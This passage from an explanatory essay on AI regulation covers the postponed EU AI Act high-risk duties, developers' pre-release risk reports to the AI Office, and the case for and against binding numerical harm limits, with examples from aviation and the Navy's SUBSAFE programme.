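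These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). According to the law firm Garrigues, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as education and employment, and from August 2, 2028 to systems that are part of regulated products. If the hospital group's drafting system counts as a high-risk medical device, the later date applies.

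One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect. Standards could settle practical questions that the Act leaves open, such as how to estimate a risk when data is scarce.

#### What developers report

Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed the Code must send the EU's AI Office a report with its risk estimates. The report must compare the risk with and without safeguards, justify the decision to proceed, and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This list could be especially useful, because a regulator can use it to decide what to watch for after the release. The Code requires developers to publish only summaries, and only where necessary, so outside researchers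 may never see the estimates.

Touzet and colleagues, whose review included documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, report that the risk estimates developers had published by late 2025 were largely measurements of capabilities. Readers can't learn from such measurements how much harm to expect. Jackson and colleagues add that many published thresholds are unclear about who is using the model. A system that gives a novice little help could be much more dangerous when an expert uses it, and a developer that tests only with novices would miss this.

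### The case for binding numerical limits

Touzet and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement, which they offer as one option among several. Developers would estimate the harm from a model, independent experts would audit the estimate, and regulators would compare it with a limit set in advance before allowing a release. The argument for making such limits binding runs roughly as follows:

1. Above some level, a risk to the public is unacceptable, even if the model is useful.
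2. Developers can estimate the risk accurately enough to compare it with a limit.
3. Their estimates remain trustworthy when a release depends on them.
4. A risk below the limit is tolerable.
5. Therefore, regulators should set limits in units of harm and block models that exceed them.

#### Benefits

A fixed limit can do harm if it ignores benefits. Suppose doctors who wrote every instruction by hand would cause 20 serious harms a year. A limit of two a year would ban a drafting system that causes 10.5, and patients would suffer 9.5 more harms each year. For a product like this, regulators should compare the system with its alternative. Caputo and colleagues also want to weigh the benefits of advanced AI, but they think nobody can yet measure them well enough for a fair comparison.

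This objection is weaker for catastrophes, because many of the victims would never have agreed to the risk or gained much from the model. A regulator could also use the limit as a ceiling and, below it, apply a principle from aviation that risks should be made "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

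#### False precision

Estimates of rare harms may be too uncertain to compare with any limit. The hospital group's three experts estimated that 1, 10 and 200 in 1,000 similar groups would get a faulty update each year. With a limit of 50 in 1,000, the hospitals could use the system if they pooled the estimates by taking the median, 10, but not if they took the average, 70.

Verbal thresholds don't avoid this uncertainty, since someone still has to judge whether an increase in risk is "significant", but they don't give a false impression of accuracy. For risks whose estimates are too uncertain to use, Caputo and colleagues prefer tiers based on detailed scenarios, or on capabilities if even scenarios are unworkable. They consider cybersecurity the best place to start with numbers, because small AI-assisted attacks will probably come before large ones and victims will report many of them. That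 seems right, although SaferAI's wide ranges suggest that even a cyber limit would need a large safety margin.

#### Estimates by an interested party

A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to underestimate its risk, and could do so without making any single implausible claim. If a risk model multiplies five uncertain factors, and the developer picks a defensible value for each that is half the best estimate, the estimated risk falls by a factor of 32. An auditor can rerun a benchmark, but would find it much harder to prove that each of the five values is too low.

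Experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues held suggested that developers build the basic risk model and outside evaluators challenge it using their own information. They also suggested that no organisation both advise a developer and audit it. Caputo and colleagues propose that government AI security institutes supply estimates of the threat environment. If an institute estimated how many criminal groups exist and how often they attack, the developer would have fewer numbers to choose. These measures would make it harder for a developer to underestimate risk, though it would still control much of the evidence about its own model.

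#### Harms that no probability excuses

Some people think no chance of a terrible harm is small enough to tolerate. Touzet and colleagues argue that the probability of the most severe harms must be zero, and that regulators should require proof of safety instead of a low estimate. Other industries already have some requirements that don't depend on probability. For example, an aircraft must be able to climb safely after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens.

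The US Navy goes further in SUBSAFE, its programme for keeping submarines watertight. To certify a submarine, engineers need evidence from measurements and tests that others can verify. They can't use probabilistic risk estimates for this, because nobody can verify them.

These rules are a good reason not to rely on a numerical limit alone, but they don't bring the risk to zero. An aircraft that can climb on its remaining engine can still crash for another reason. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can currently prove the safety of advanced AI models, because their behaviour is too varied and too poorly understood to test against a fixed list of accidents. Until that changes, requiring proof that a model can't cause a certain harm would effectively ban any model that might cause it. A government could decide that a ban is justified for a harm as severe as human extinction, but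 it should then weigh the ban's benefits and drawbacks openly instead of presenting the ban as a safety test that developers could pass.
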